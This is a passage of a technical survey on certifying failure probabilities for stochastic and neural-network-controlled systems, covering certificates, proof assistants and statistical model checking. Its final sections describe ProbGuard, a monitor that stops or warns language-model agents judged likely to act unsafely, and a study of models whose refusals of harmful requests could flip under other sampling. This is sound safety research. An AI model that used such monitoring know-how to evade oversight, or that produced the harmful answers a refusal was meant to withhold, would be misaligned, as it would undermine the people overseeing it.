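The policy chooses a between 0 and 0.6, u₁ and u₂ are parameters, and the noise is uniform between −0.75 and 0.25. Outside that range the object stays where it is. The program looks for parameter values at which some policy reaches 90 with probability at least 0.9, and for values at which every policy stays below 90 with probability at least 0.1. It chooses polynomial templates, passes the resulting constraints to a solver, and splits the parameter range wherever it can prove neither claim.

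With u₂ fixed at 1 and u₁ between −1 and 1, the program settled at least 87.5% of the range in 83 seconds with one solver and 154 seconds with another. In one of the other two variants, neither solver reached that level within 15 minutes. The experiments had one position variable and at most two parameters, whereas parameter lifting has handled finite models with 100 parameters. Mallik and Žikelić say theirs is the first algorithm for parametric MDPs with general state and action spaces, and list scalability as future work.

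One of the certificates they print also shows why checking matters. It is

V = −0.00002 − u₁ + 0.011s,

and its purpose is to show that, for u₂ = 1 and u₁ between −0.25 and −0.125, every policy keeps the object at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1. But a policy that always chooses a = 0.6 moves the object up by between 0.1 and 0.225 per step on average, so V rises and the condition fails. The claim is false as printed, since this policy takes the object past 90 more than 99% of the time. The range may simply be a misprint, because the same formula passes every condition for u₁ between −0.5 and −0.375. The soundness theorem for the rule isn't affected, but it applies only to functions that really meet the conditions.

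### Properties of infinite behaviour

Certificates also exist for the ω-regular properties, a broad class of requirements on infinite behaviour. Each property combines conditions of the form "A happens only finitely often, or B happens infinitely often". For infinite chains, the earlier certificates that were simple enough to construct automatically were incomplete, so a system could have a property that none of them could prove.

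Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues illustrate the gap with a casino that lends money. A gambler bets one dollar at a time on a coin that is fair except when the gambler is in debt. While in debt, the gambler can keep borrowing but wins with a probability below one half. They ask whether the gambler will eventually go into debt and stay there forever.

If a gambler in debt wins each bet with probability 0.4, the debt behaves like the reserve at the start of this section. From a debt of one dollar, the gambler gets back to zero with probability 2/3, so each fall into debt is permanent with probability 1/3. The chance of recovering ten times in a row is about 1.7%. A solvent gambler plays with a fair coin and falls into debt with probability 1, so the gambler ends in permanent debt with probability 1.

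The earlier, simpler kind of certificate couldn't prove this because the average time for a solvent gambler to fall into debt is infinite. The new rule's certificate doesn't need that average to be finite. While the gambler holds s ≥ 0 dollars, W(s) = s + 1 stays the same on average after each bet and falls by 1 with probability 1/2. Because W stays the same on average, it grows to infinity only with probability 0. Because it can fall by 1 on each bet, a run of losses takes it from anywhere below a given level to 0 with at least a fixed positive probability.

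The general rule has the same structure. For each requirement, one certificate shows that from a chosen region (debt, in this example), the system returns to A with probability at most some constant less than 1. Another shows that, with probability 1, the system keeps reaching that region or B unless it leaves a larger region on which the whole proof depends. An ordinary safety certificate bounds the probability of leaving the larger region.

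For chains with countably many states, the rule can prove every ω-regular property that holds with probability 1. If the probability is less than 1, the rule can prove a lower bound as close to the true probability as the user likes. Finding the certificates automatically and extending the result to MDPs are open problems. For continuous states, the decomposition into regions still works, but no complete rule is known for showing that the system reaches a region with probability 1.

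### What proof assistants have checked

These soundness and completeness results are proofs on paper. A proof assistant can check such a rule once, for all chains, or check that a particular system has a particular bound. Checking a particular system requires a formal definition of the system and a proof that its certificate meets the rule's conditions.

A kernel-checked bound for the reserve would need little theory. An induction on the number of steps is enough, as with finite certificates. The induction uses only the calculation at the start of this section and the one-step equation, which Hölzl has already proved in Isabelle for chains with infinitely many states.

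Continuous states take more work. In *Markov Processes in Isabelle/HOL*, Hölzl (2017) constructs random processes on arbitrary state spaces, such as a particle whose next position follows a normal distribution. The user has to prove that each function is measurable so that the integrals make sense. At the time, he had not yet carried over his existing theorems about countable chains.

Lean's mathematical library also includes Doob's martingale convergence theorems, which Kexing Ying and Rémy Degenne formalised, and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs has a martingale development by Ata Keskin. Abate notes that safety certificates rely on maximal inequalities such as Ville's, while rules for termination and ω-regular properties use convergence theorems. The safety rule therefore needs the least of this theory and is the easiest to formalise.

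Program logics connect such arguments to actual code. *Error Credits* (2024) introduces Eris, a logic for bounding the probability that a program returns a wrong result. Its developers mechanised it in the proof assistant Rocq, building on the Iris framework. The proof starts with error credits equal to the claimed bound. As *An Iris for Expected Cost Analysis* (2024) explains, at each random choice the prover can divide the credits among the branches in any way that doesn't raise their expected value, and uses them to cover outcomes that violate the specification.

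This is the supermartingale condition again. For a program that simulates the reserve, the proof would hold (2/3)ˣ credits when the reserve is x. It would hold fewer credits after a step up and more after a step down, but the average would stay the same. At 0 it would hold one credit, which is enough to cover failure with probability 1. An adequacy theorem then turns the proof in the logic into a bound on the program's actual probability of error.

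A user of Eris has to supply the argument but gets a kernel-checked theorem about the program's code. Mallik and Žikelić's tool finds the argument itself, but trusting its answer means trusting Python code and external solvers. The two approaches could be combined, since a proof assistant can check a polynomial certificate without trusting the tool that found it. That check would have rejected the certificate with the wrong parameter range.

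## What can be certified about a system steered by a neural network?

The certificate for the reserve was a simple formula, (2/3)ˣ. When a neural network steers the system, the next state depends on hundreds or thousands of trained weights, and there may be no simple formula. Researchers therefore often train another neural network as the certificate, then prove that it satisfies the required inequalities. The states are usually continuous, such as positions and speeds.

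### The learner–verifier loop

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, study reach-avoid requirements, which ask that the system reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. Their starting point is a positive function V with three properties:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
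- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the goal where V is below 1/(1 − ρ), V falls on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 in one step.

Multiplying V by 1 − ρ gives a certificate of the earlier kind with a starting value of at most 1 − ρ, so Ville's inequality bounds the probability of failure. The fixed decrease also keeps the system from wandering forever, because a positive function can't keep falling by ε.

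The process starts with a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. A program called the learner trains the certificate network and adjusts the controller. Another program, the verifier, then checks the inequalities over the whole region of states and returns any states that violate them to the learner for more training. The loop may never succeed, but poor training can't produce a false proof, because the verifier doesn't rely on the learner's samples.

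### Checking one cell

Suppose a robot moves along a platform. It starts between 0.5 and 1 metres, its goal is any position up to 0.5, and the platform's edge is at 2. At each step, the controller moves it by about −0.2 metres, and noise adds a uniformly random amount between −0.4 and 0.4. The certificate at position x is V(x) = 20ˣ⁻¹ up to the edge and 20 beyond it. V is 1 at x = 1 and 20 at the edge, so it can prove a success probability of at least 0.95.

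The verifier splits the positions into small intervals, or cells. For the cell centred at x = 1, where the controller's action is exactly −0.2, it must first bound the average of V after one step from the centre. When V is a neural network, this average is an integral with no convenient formula, so the verifier splits the noise range into pieces, multiplies the probability of each piece by the highest value V can take there, and adds the results. The exact average is 0.69, and this method gives an upper bound of 0.92 with four equal pieces and 0.80 with eight.

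Interval bound propagation bounds a network's output by passing ranges through the network one layer at a time. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b lies between 0 and 2, a neuron that computes max(0, 2a − b + 1) has an output between 0 and 3. The computed range always contains every possible output, but it can be too wide because the method ignores relationships between a and b, much as parameter lifting ignores the relationship between p and 1 − p.

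The verifier must also cover the other positions in the cell. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Here V has a slope of at most about 60, just before the edge. Suppose the controller's output changes by at most 0.5 metres per metre of position. Two robots that start a distance r apart and meet the same noise then end at most 1.5r apart, so their values of V differ by at most 90r. The lowest value of V in a cell of half-width r is 20⁻ʳ, so the cell passes if

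0.80 < 20⁻ʳ − 90r.

For a half-width of 2 millimetres, the right-hand side is 0.81 and the cell passes. For 1 centimetre, it is 0.07 and the cell fails, even though V falls on average from every position in it. The verifier can fix this by splitting the cell. If the average at the centre were higher than V, splitting wouldn't help, and the verifier would have to send that state back to the learner.

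### Why high probabilities are expensive

Proving a higher success probability requires a steeper certificate V. If the starting and unsafe states are one unit apart, V must have a slope of at least 19 somewhere to prove a success probability of 95%, and at least 999,999 to prove 99.9999%. The steeper V is, the smaller the cells must be.

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which reduces these minimum slopes to 3.0 and 13.8. In the platform example, a change of position now multiplies V by a limited factor instead of adding up to 90r, and the condition becomes

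ln 0.80 < −3r − 4.5r.

The half-width can then be about 3 centimetres. If the controller's action is −0.2 at every cell centre, covering the positions from 0.5 to 2 takes about 25 cells instead of about 340. Badings and colleagues used this change and tighter Lipschitz bounds to verify specifications with success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

### Putting the bounds into the training

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) merges the learner and the verifier. The training loss is the sum, over all cells, of the largest possible violation of each inequality. If the loss reaches zero, no state in any cell violates the inequalities, which proves the certificate. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the inequalities by a wide margin.

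Kong and colleagues study systems that run in continuous time, with noise that acts at every instant. The condition on averages therefore applies to V's average rate of change, which depends on V's slope and curvature. They write this rate as another network and bound it over each cell. They don't need to split the noise, but V must be smooth, so they use sigmoid neurons instead of the more common kind, whose output has a sharp corner.

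Every result in the next table proves a success probability of at least 0.95. The certificates are neural networks with two hidden layers, one with 64 neurons and the other with either 16 or 64.

| System | State dimensions | Controller | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Given, three hidden layers of 64 neurons | 9,227 | 7 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | Given, linear | 607 | 14 seconds |
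| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | Given, linear | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | Given, linear | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Given, linear | 342,208 | 32 hours |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Trained, 8 hidden neurons | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion, goal away from zero | 2 | Trained, 16 hidden neurons | 1,681 | 6 minutes |
| Lorenz system | 3 | Trained, linear | 68,502 | 4 hours |
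| XV-15 aircraft | 3 | Trained, 64 hidden neurons | 167,411 | 23 hours |

The XV-15 is a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft that has to move safely from near-hover to forward flight. Its state consists of airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt. In simulation, all four trained controllers reached their goals in every run. Kong and colleagues set the proved figure of 0.95 as their target, so the true probability may be well above it.

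Their method also went further than a 2025 method by Neustroev and colleagues, which trains the certificate and then checks it. The 2025 method ran out of memory on the three-dimensional Brownian system, with 434,186 cells.

### What blocks the sixth dimension

The largest system here with a proof over the whole region has five dimensions, and its controller is a fixed linear formula. The largest with a trained controller that has a hidden layer has three dimensions. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the Brownian benchmark, adding the fifth dimension made the calculation 27 times slower. If a sixth slowed it by the same factor, the calculation would take about five weeks.

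A few lines of algebra are enough to certify the benchmark in higher dimensions. Let V be the sum of the tenth powers of the coordinates, divided by its largest value on the starting states. The pull towards zero contributes −15V to V's average rate of change, the noise contributes 1.8V, and the coupling between neighbouring coordinates contributes at most 12.9V, so V falls on average in any number of dimensions. With the published starting and unsafe sets, this proves a success probability of at least 96% in five dimensions and at least 97% in ten. The algebra is short because the system has such a regular structure. A general method needs the cells because systems such as aircraft lack that regularity.

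In ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues instead tested the inequalities at a million random states and adjusted the last layer of the certificate network until they held at every state tested. This took 94 seconds. The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the inequalities hold except on a set of states with probability at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ under the sampling distribution.

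This is much weaker than it looks. The region is 200 units wide in each direction, and in ten dimensions the allowed exceptions could fill a cube more than 80 units wide, while the goal is only 50 units wide. Every run could pass through such a cube, so the method's success probability of 0.999994 holds only if the inequalities also hold on the untested exceptions, as Kong and colleagues state.

### Turning the system into a finite model

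A model checker can also check these systems if the cells become the states of a finite model. For each pair of cells, a program calculates the lowest and highest probability of moving from a point in the first cell to the second. The result is an interval Markov chain if the controller is fixed, or an interval MDP if its action is not yet chosen. The worst-case probability that PRISM or Storm computes for this model is also a bound for the original system.

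In the platform example with a constant action of −0.2, a robot in the cell between 0.9 and 1.0 metres moves to the cell between 1.1 and 1.2 metres with probability 0 if it starts at the lower end of its cell and 0.125 if it starts at the upper end. The finite model records only that this probability lies between 0 and 0.125, so its worst case can place the robot at the upper end of its cell after every step. With cells 0.4 metres wide, the robot in this worst case is as likely to move up a cell as down one, so the model loses the controller's entire effect.

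In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Edoardo Bacci and David Parker built an MDP that covers the possible behaviour of a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning. They then used probabilistic model checking to bound the probability that the controller stays safe over a limited number of steps. In 2022 they used interval MDPs to cover policies that choose their actions at random.

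Abate describes continuing work on finite models, including methods that learn the model from samples, but notes that such models tend to take a lot of time or memory. A certificate requires no finite model, so the verifier checks a few inequalities per cell instead of bounding the transition probabilities between pairs of cells. However, a model checker can use one finite model to check many different properties, and can give both an upper and a lower bound on each probability. A failed search for a certificate gives no information about the system's safety.

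### Certificates that change with time

A single certificate must hold at every time step, so it may need to be a complicated function. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) instead uses a different polynomial for each number of remaining steps. The polynomial for i steps gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely within i steps. Outside the goal and the unsafe set, this polynomial can be no higher than the average value of the polynomial for i − 1 steps at the next state, plus a small allowance. The allowances, which are subtracted from the final bound, are needed because polynomials are continuous and the true probability can jump at the edge of the goal.

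This is value iteration with inequalities instead of equations. For a reach-avoid requirement, a lower bound on the probability of success within a limited time also holds for unlimited time, because extra steps can only add successful runs. Unlimited time is therefore easier to handle for a reach-avoid requirement than for a requirement to stay safe forever.

For a linear model of an aircraft with three state dimensions, a single polynomial of degree 20 gave a lower bound of only 0 on the probability of success. A polynomial of degree 24 gave a bound of 0.90 in about seven minutes, and time-varying polynomials of degree 6 gave 0.98 in 69 seconds. For a model of temperatures in three rooms, time-varying polynomials gave a bound of 0.79 in 100 minutes, close to the 0.82 observed in simulation, while a single polynomial of degree 8 gave no useful bound. When Mazouz and colleagues let the program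 choose a linear controller for the rooms as well, it proved a bound of 0.99 in just under four hours.

These experiments contain no neural networks, but they are relevant to neural certificates because Mazouz and colleagues argue that time-invariant certificates require larger networks, which are harder to verify. The worst-case running time of their own method grows with the cube of the number of polynomial coefficients, and a polynomial of degree 6 has 84 coefficients in three variables but 8,008 in ten.

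### Using the value function as the certificate

Reinforcement learning often trains a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, this function can serve as a certificate that a property holds with probability 1.

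Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 at every step it spends docked, with discount factor γ = 0.9. The value of being docked forever is 10. If an undocked robot docks with probability one half at each step and otherwise stays where it is, its value v satisfies v = 0.9(0.5 × 10 + 0.5v), so v is about 8.18. Subtracting each value from 10 gives a function W that is 0 at the dock and 1.82 elsewhere. If the robot starts outside the dock, the expected value of W after one step is 0.91, so W decreases on average, as a certificate must.

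The same construction works for ω-regular properties on finite, countable and continuous state spaces. One of its theorems also requires a uniform limit on the average time to reach the rewarded states from the states that need a fixed decrease. The construction doesn't bound a failure probability between 0 and 1, so it can't certify the fast robot, which crashes with probability 0.1.

Abate and colleagues tested their rewards on small, finite grid-worlds. They solved the value equations instead of training a network, checked the certificate conditions, and confirmed the probabilities with PRISM. A trained network would only approximate the value function, and even a very small error could make it fail the check. With γ = 0.99 and an average wait of up to 1,000 steps, their theorem guarantees a decrease of only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per step, for a function whose values can reach 100.

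### What has to be trusted

All these proofs assume that the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise are known. In the platform example with a constant action of −0.2, V still falls on average if the noise ranges over ±0.6 metres instead of ±0.4, but not if it ranges over ±0.7. The proof cannot be used to detect whether the real noise is larger than assumed. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about checking a certificate while the system runs. The proofs also assume that the controller receives the true state, so they do not cover errors in a camera or classifier.

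The verifier's code is another possible source of error. Rounding can make its bounds invalid, as in interval iteration. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jia and Rinard used numerical errors in 2020 to refute robustness claims about neural networks. A proof can also apply to the wrong network, because developers usually convert a trained network to another file format before verifying it. George and colleagues warn that this conversion can change what the network computes, for instance through a different padding convention.

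Numerical results can be hard to interpret even without a network. For one of their one-dimensional systems, Mazouz and colleagues list two different lower bounds on the probability of staying safe for unlimited time, 0.92 and 1.00. Each calculation uses a single polynomial of degree 20, and the two table rows differ only in a time limit that the calculation doesn't use. The discrepancy may come from a misprint or from the floating-point solver. An exact check of the polynomials would show whether either bound has a valid proof.

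### How much a proof assistant can check

Marabou, a widely used neural-network verifier, can produce proofs of its results for a smaller program to check, as with the certificates for finite MDPs. But *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that this checker is also written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so its answers are open to the same doubts as the verifier's.

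Desmartin and colleagues used the proof assistant Imandra to build a checker for Marabou's proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification. The paper notes that newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees still lack this kind of checking, and suggests developing it in Rocq because of Rocq's strong probability libraries.

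A proof about a network also has to connect to a proof about the system it steers. Vehicle, a tool for specifying properties of neural networks, can export these properties to proof assistants. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes exports to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In Imandra, a property established by an external verifier becomes an axiom, accepted without proof. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug delivery, confirms that Vehicle doesn't yet supply certificates that a proof assistant could check. A proof assistant's kernel can verify every later step, but the claim about the network rests entirely on the external verifier.

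*Vancomycert* also describes VerSAILLE, which starts from a set of control actions proved safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Any network that always chooses from this set inherits the safety guarantee, which has no time limit. Its developers demonstrated VerSAILLE on aircraft collision avoidance. Retraining the network doesn't require a new safety proof for the set, but a verifier must show that the new network stays within it.

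TorchLean represents the neural network in Lean as a graph of simple operations, which users can interpret over exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. Other programs can search for bounds on the network's output, and Lean checks the results against this graph. George and colleagues do not verify the code for graphics processors, and explicitly assume that it is correct. Their library also defines MDPs and includes control examples, so it contains several of the parts that a full probabilistic proof would need. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model produces certificates, and automatic solvers and Lean verify them.

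As of October 2026, there appears to be no published case of a proof assistant's kernel checking a complete bound on the failure probability of a system with a neural controller. Such a proof would have to define the system and its noise, show that the certificate network satisfies the inequalities in every cell, and derive the probability bound from those inequalities. For the five-dimensional Brownian system, evaluating the certificate network once per cell takes about 470 million multiplications, and bounding its slope and curvature takes more. A verified checker compiled to machine code could handle these calculations much more easily than a kernel working through each step. A discrete-time system would be simpler to start with, because the continuous-time rule also needs a formal theory of stochastic differential equations.

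## What can be certified when the Markov chain is estimated from data?

The proofs in the previous section assumed the noise distribution was known. When the probabilities are estimated from data, a certified result gives both a bound on the probability of failure and the confidence that this bound is correct.

Suppose developers test the fast robot's image classifier on 1,000 labelled obstacles and it misses 100. The best estimate of its miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be higher. A Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of misses, gives an upper limit of 11.7% with 95% confidence. By the earlier formula m/(m + 0.9), the robot's crash probability is then at most 0.115, with the same confidence.

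The 0.115 describes the robot's outings. The 95% means that if the developers repeated the test many times with new obstacles, at least 95% of the resulting limits would be at or above the true miss rate. Someone who relies on a hundred such certificates from separate tests should allow for about five false ones. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) applies this kind of interval to a perception model learned from labelled data, and its guarantee also holds with a stated probability over the random training data.

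### Rare events inside a loop

Small errors can grow when a system repeats the same step many times. Suppose a program keeps calling an unreliable service. At each step it succeeds with probability 10⁻³, fails for good with probability 10⁻⁵, and otherwise tries again. Its overall failure probability is

10⁻⁵ / (10⁻³ + 10⁻⁵) = 1/101 ≈ 0.0099.

If each of the two estimates is wrong by 10⁻⁴, so that the true probabilities are 9 × 10⁻⁴ for success and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for failure, the overall failure probability is about 0.11, eleven times the estimate. The program spends an average of 990 steps in the loop and runs the same small risk at each one.

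Relative errors don't grow in this way. If the true value of the 10⁻⁵ is 10% higher, the overall failure probability is also about 10% higher. But estimating such a small probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about

1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.1² × p) ≈ 38 million steps.

This formula approximates the random error with a normal distribution. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, classify the textbook interval based on that approximation as unsound, because for some probabilities it misses the true value more often than it should. Hoeffding's inequality is always valid. For an absolute error of ε and an allowed chance δ of being wrong, it asks for

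ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.8 × 10¹². At one step per second, 38 million steps take about 15 months and 1.8 × 10¹² take 58,000 years.

Hoeffding's inequality needs so many samples because it always allows for a probability near one half, where counts vary most. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for every probability and become narrower when the event is rare. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also uses them instead of Hoeffding intervals because they are usually tighter.

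### Failures that never appeared

If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", n clean trials support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure probability at 95% confidence. A bound of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes three million clean trials, and a single failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. For the same bound, reducing the chance of being wrong from 5% to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many clean trials.

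The rule is much less helpful for unlimited time. If a device runs for a million steps without failing, its hazard is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, assuming the hazard is constant. But any constant hazard above zero makes eventual failure certain, so the data support only the trivial upper bound of 1 on the probability of eventual failure.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a guarantee for unlimited time generally requires knowing either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. The paper illustrates why with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, and no finite series of tails can settle which.

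If every possible transition has a probability of at least 10⁻³, for example, 3,000 samples from a state are enough to rule out a transition that never appeared, since the chance of missing a possible one is at most (1 − 10⁻³)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Someone still has to justify that minimum. An engineer may be able to justify it for a protocol that picks one of a thousand addresses, but it is hard to see how anyone could for a rare mistake by a neural network.

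### Looking at the data more than once

Suppose an engineer wants to show that a system fails at most 1% of the time, and decides to stop after 300 clean trials in a row. If the true failure probability is 2%, there is only a 0.2% chance that the first 300 trials are all clean. But if the engineer restarts the count after each failure, a run of 300 clean trials eventually appears with probability 1, after about 21,000 trials on average. The same happens if the engineer patches the system before each restart but the patches don't change the failure probability.

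Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in published algorithms that alternate between collecting data and checking whether the bound is tight enough. Most of these algorithms use the full confidence level at every check, which invalidates their correctness proofs. One earlier method avoids the error by dividing the allowed probability of error among the checks, but needs more samples than necessary.

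Confidence sequences solve the problem with intervals that are valid at all times simultaneously. One way to build them uses Ville's inequality, which earlier bounded the chance that a system ever fails. For example, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the outcomes of the trials, at odds that are fair if the failure probability is 2%. If it is 2%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars at any time therefore rules out 2% at 95% confidence. The interval at any moment contains every failure probability that such bets have not ruled out.

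In experiments, the tool that Kueffner and colleagues built needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method. Part of the reduction comes from choosing where in the model to sample next.

### Carrying the uncertainty through the model check

An interval MDP represents this uncertainty as a range for each transition probability. The user counts how often each action leads to each next state, turns the counts into intervals, and uses a model checker to compute the worst result the intervals allow. All the intervals must contain their true probabilities at once, so *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) divides the allowed probability of error equally among them. With at least the stated confidence, the interval MDP then contains the true MDP, and the worst-case result bounds the true MDP's result.

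For the retry loop, the worst case combines the highest plausible failure probability with the lowest plausible success probability. The next table assumes that the observed counts equal their expected values, and it uses 97.5% confidence for each limit, which gives 95% overall. The true answer is 0.0099.

| Steps observed | Successes | Failures | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
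| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.064 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10 | 0.019 | 1 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 100 | 0.012 | 0.44 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.14 |

With a million steps, Hoeffding's inequality can't rule out a success probability of zero, which would mean the program is certain to fail eventually. Whether the same data give a useful bound therefore depends on the choice of interval.

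An interval that is too narrow is a more serious problem. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* describes the Wilson score interval with continuity correction as a tighter alternative. But Budde and colleagues report that its coverage can fall below the stated confidence level when that level is high and for probabilities near 0 or 1. Both conditions are common in safety work, where failures are rare and a model with many transitions needs high confidence in each.

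Separate intervals also ignore dependencies between probabilities. If the same classifier error affects a thousand states, they let the error be high in some states and low in others, and each state needs its own data. A parametric model can use one symbol for the error everywhere and pool the observations. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, distinguishes two ways to treat such a parameter. If only its range is known, the bound has to hold for the worst value in that range. If the parameter varies randomly, as wind does between drone flights, sampled values can support a bound that holds with a stated probability over that variation.

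Sometimes a trained model supplies the transition probabilities. In *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, Maaz and Chan (2025) study chains in which a regression or a neural network predicts, for example, how likely a patient is to move between stages of a disease. Their program first bounds each prediction over a whole group, such as all patients over 60, then carries these bounds through the chain's equations and solves an optimisation problem for the highest or lowest result. This proves what the trained model implies for everyone in the group, but the proof includes no confidence level for the model's predictions, so a patient's real risk could still lie outside the bounds.

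### How accurate is a learned chain?

Theorems from 2020 relate the accuracy of a learned Markov chain to the number of observations it was learned from. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses these theorems for a monitor of language-model agents.

One theorem concerns the probability that a system fails before it returns to its starting state. The learner records complete runs and sets each transition probability to its observed frequency. The learned chain's failure probability then equals the share of recorded runs that failed, so it is as accurate an estimate as counting failures directly. For the retry loop, estimating the failure probability of 0.0099 to within 10% takes about 38,000 runs of 990 steps each, which is again about 38 million steps.

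A stronger theorem covers every property in CTL, a temporal logic related to PCTL, with a single learned chain. It requires knowing which transitions are possible and assigning each one a positive probability, even if it never appeared in the data. Without this smoothing, a rare transition could be missing from the learned chain, which could change a reachability probability from 1 to 0.

The required amount of data depends on the chain's conditioning. Call a state undecided if it can still lead to failure but hasn't yet. Let c be the lowest probability, from any undecided state, of leaving the undecided states within ℓ steps. If the estimated probabilities at each state are wrong by at most η in total, the overall failure probability is wrong by at most

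ℓη / c.

In the retry loop, ℓ is 1 and c is 0.00101, so an error can grow by a factor of up to 990. The required number of samples increases with the square of this factor. With the theorem's allowance for smoothing, that number is multiplied by (1.1 × 990)², or about 1.2 million.

### Monitoring an agent with a learned chain

In ProbGuard, a domain expert first chooses a list of yes-or-no conditions. For a household agent, they might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away too long". Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state, so n conditions give at most 2ⁿ states. The program records runs of the agent, translates them into abstract states, and counts the transitions. It then adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible.

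While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up its current abstract state and uses PRISM to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, and learned each chain from 30 runs:

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
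|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warning is probably more useful than stopping the agent at the same threshold. It prevents about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes and keeps four fifths of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent prevents more harm, but the agent finishes only one task in ten.

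ProbGuard also monitored Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. It warned before every violation in seven simulated scenarios. With θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with three of the seven less than a second ahead. With θ = 0.7 the longest warning time increased to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

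These measurements show that the monitor is useful, but none of them is a certified bound. Wang and colleagues calculate that, under the stronger theorem, the household chains need between 530 and 100,000 runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The driving chains are so badly conditioned, with error factors of 10⁷ to 10⁸, that Wang and colleagues instead use the theorem for a single property, which requires 185 to 1,016 runs. They used 30 runs in both cases and describe this as deliberately below what certification requires. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 runs determine a failure probability only to within about 0.25. Even if none of the 30 runs failed, the upper bound on the failure probability would be no better than about 10%.

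More runs would not solve every problem. The theorem for a single property covers the failure probability from the start of a run, but the monitor needs the probability from the agent's current state. Both theorems also use a stopping rule by Chen. Budde and colleagues report that Chen's sequential methods seem sound in practice, but that their soundness is unproven for probabilities near one half, and that only a one-sided version of it is proven for other probabilities.

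Smoothing can also inflate the estimated probability of failure. Suppose the agent is in some state for 10,000 steps, leaves it safely ten times and never fails. Adding 1 to each count gives eleven safe exits and one failure, so the learned chain predicts failure with probability 1/12, or about 8%. The stronger theorem limits this effect by calculating the added amount from the data, but ProbGuard always adds 1.

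Finally, the learned chain describes the agent without a monitor. ProbGuard adds a warning to the prompt to change the agent's behavior, so the chain may no longer apply after a warning. The 14.07% in the table is a measured rate for the monitored agent, and the chain provides no bound on it.

### Reading a chain from a language model

Kapoor and colleagues avoid estimating transition probabilities, because the language model supplies the exact probability of every next token in their chain of partial texts. They use this to study models that refuse a harmful request but might have answered it if different tokens had been sampled.

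At each step, the program keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two. After eight tokens there are at most 256 texts. Another language model judges which are harmful, and the program adds up their probabilities. It assigns all the discarded probability to a state labelled "unknown".

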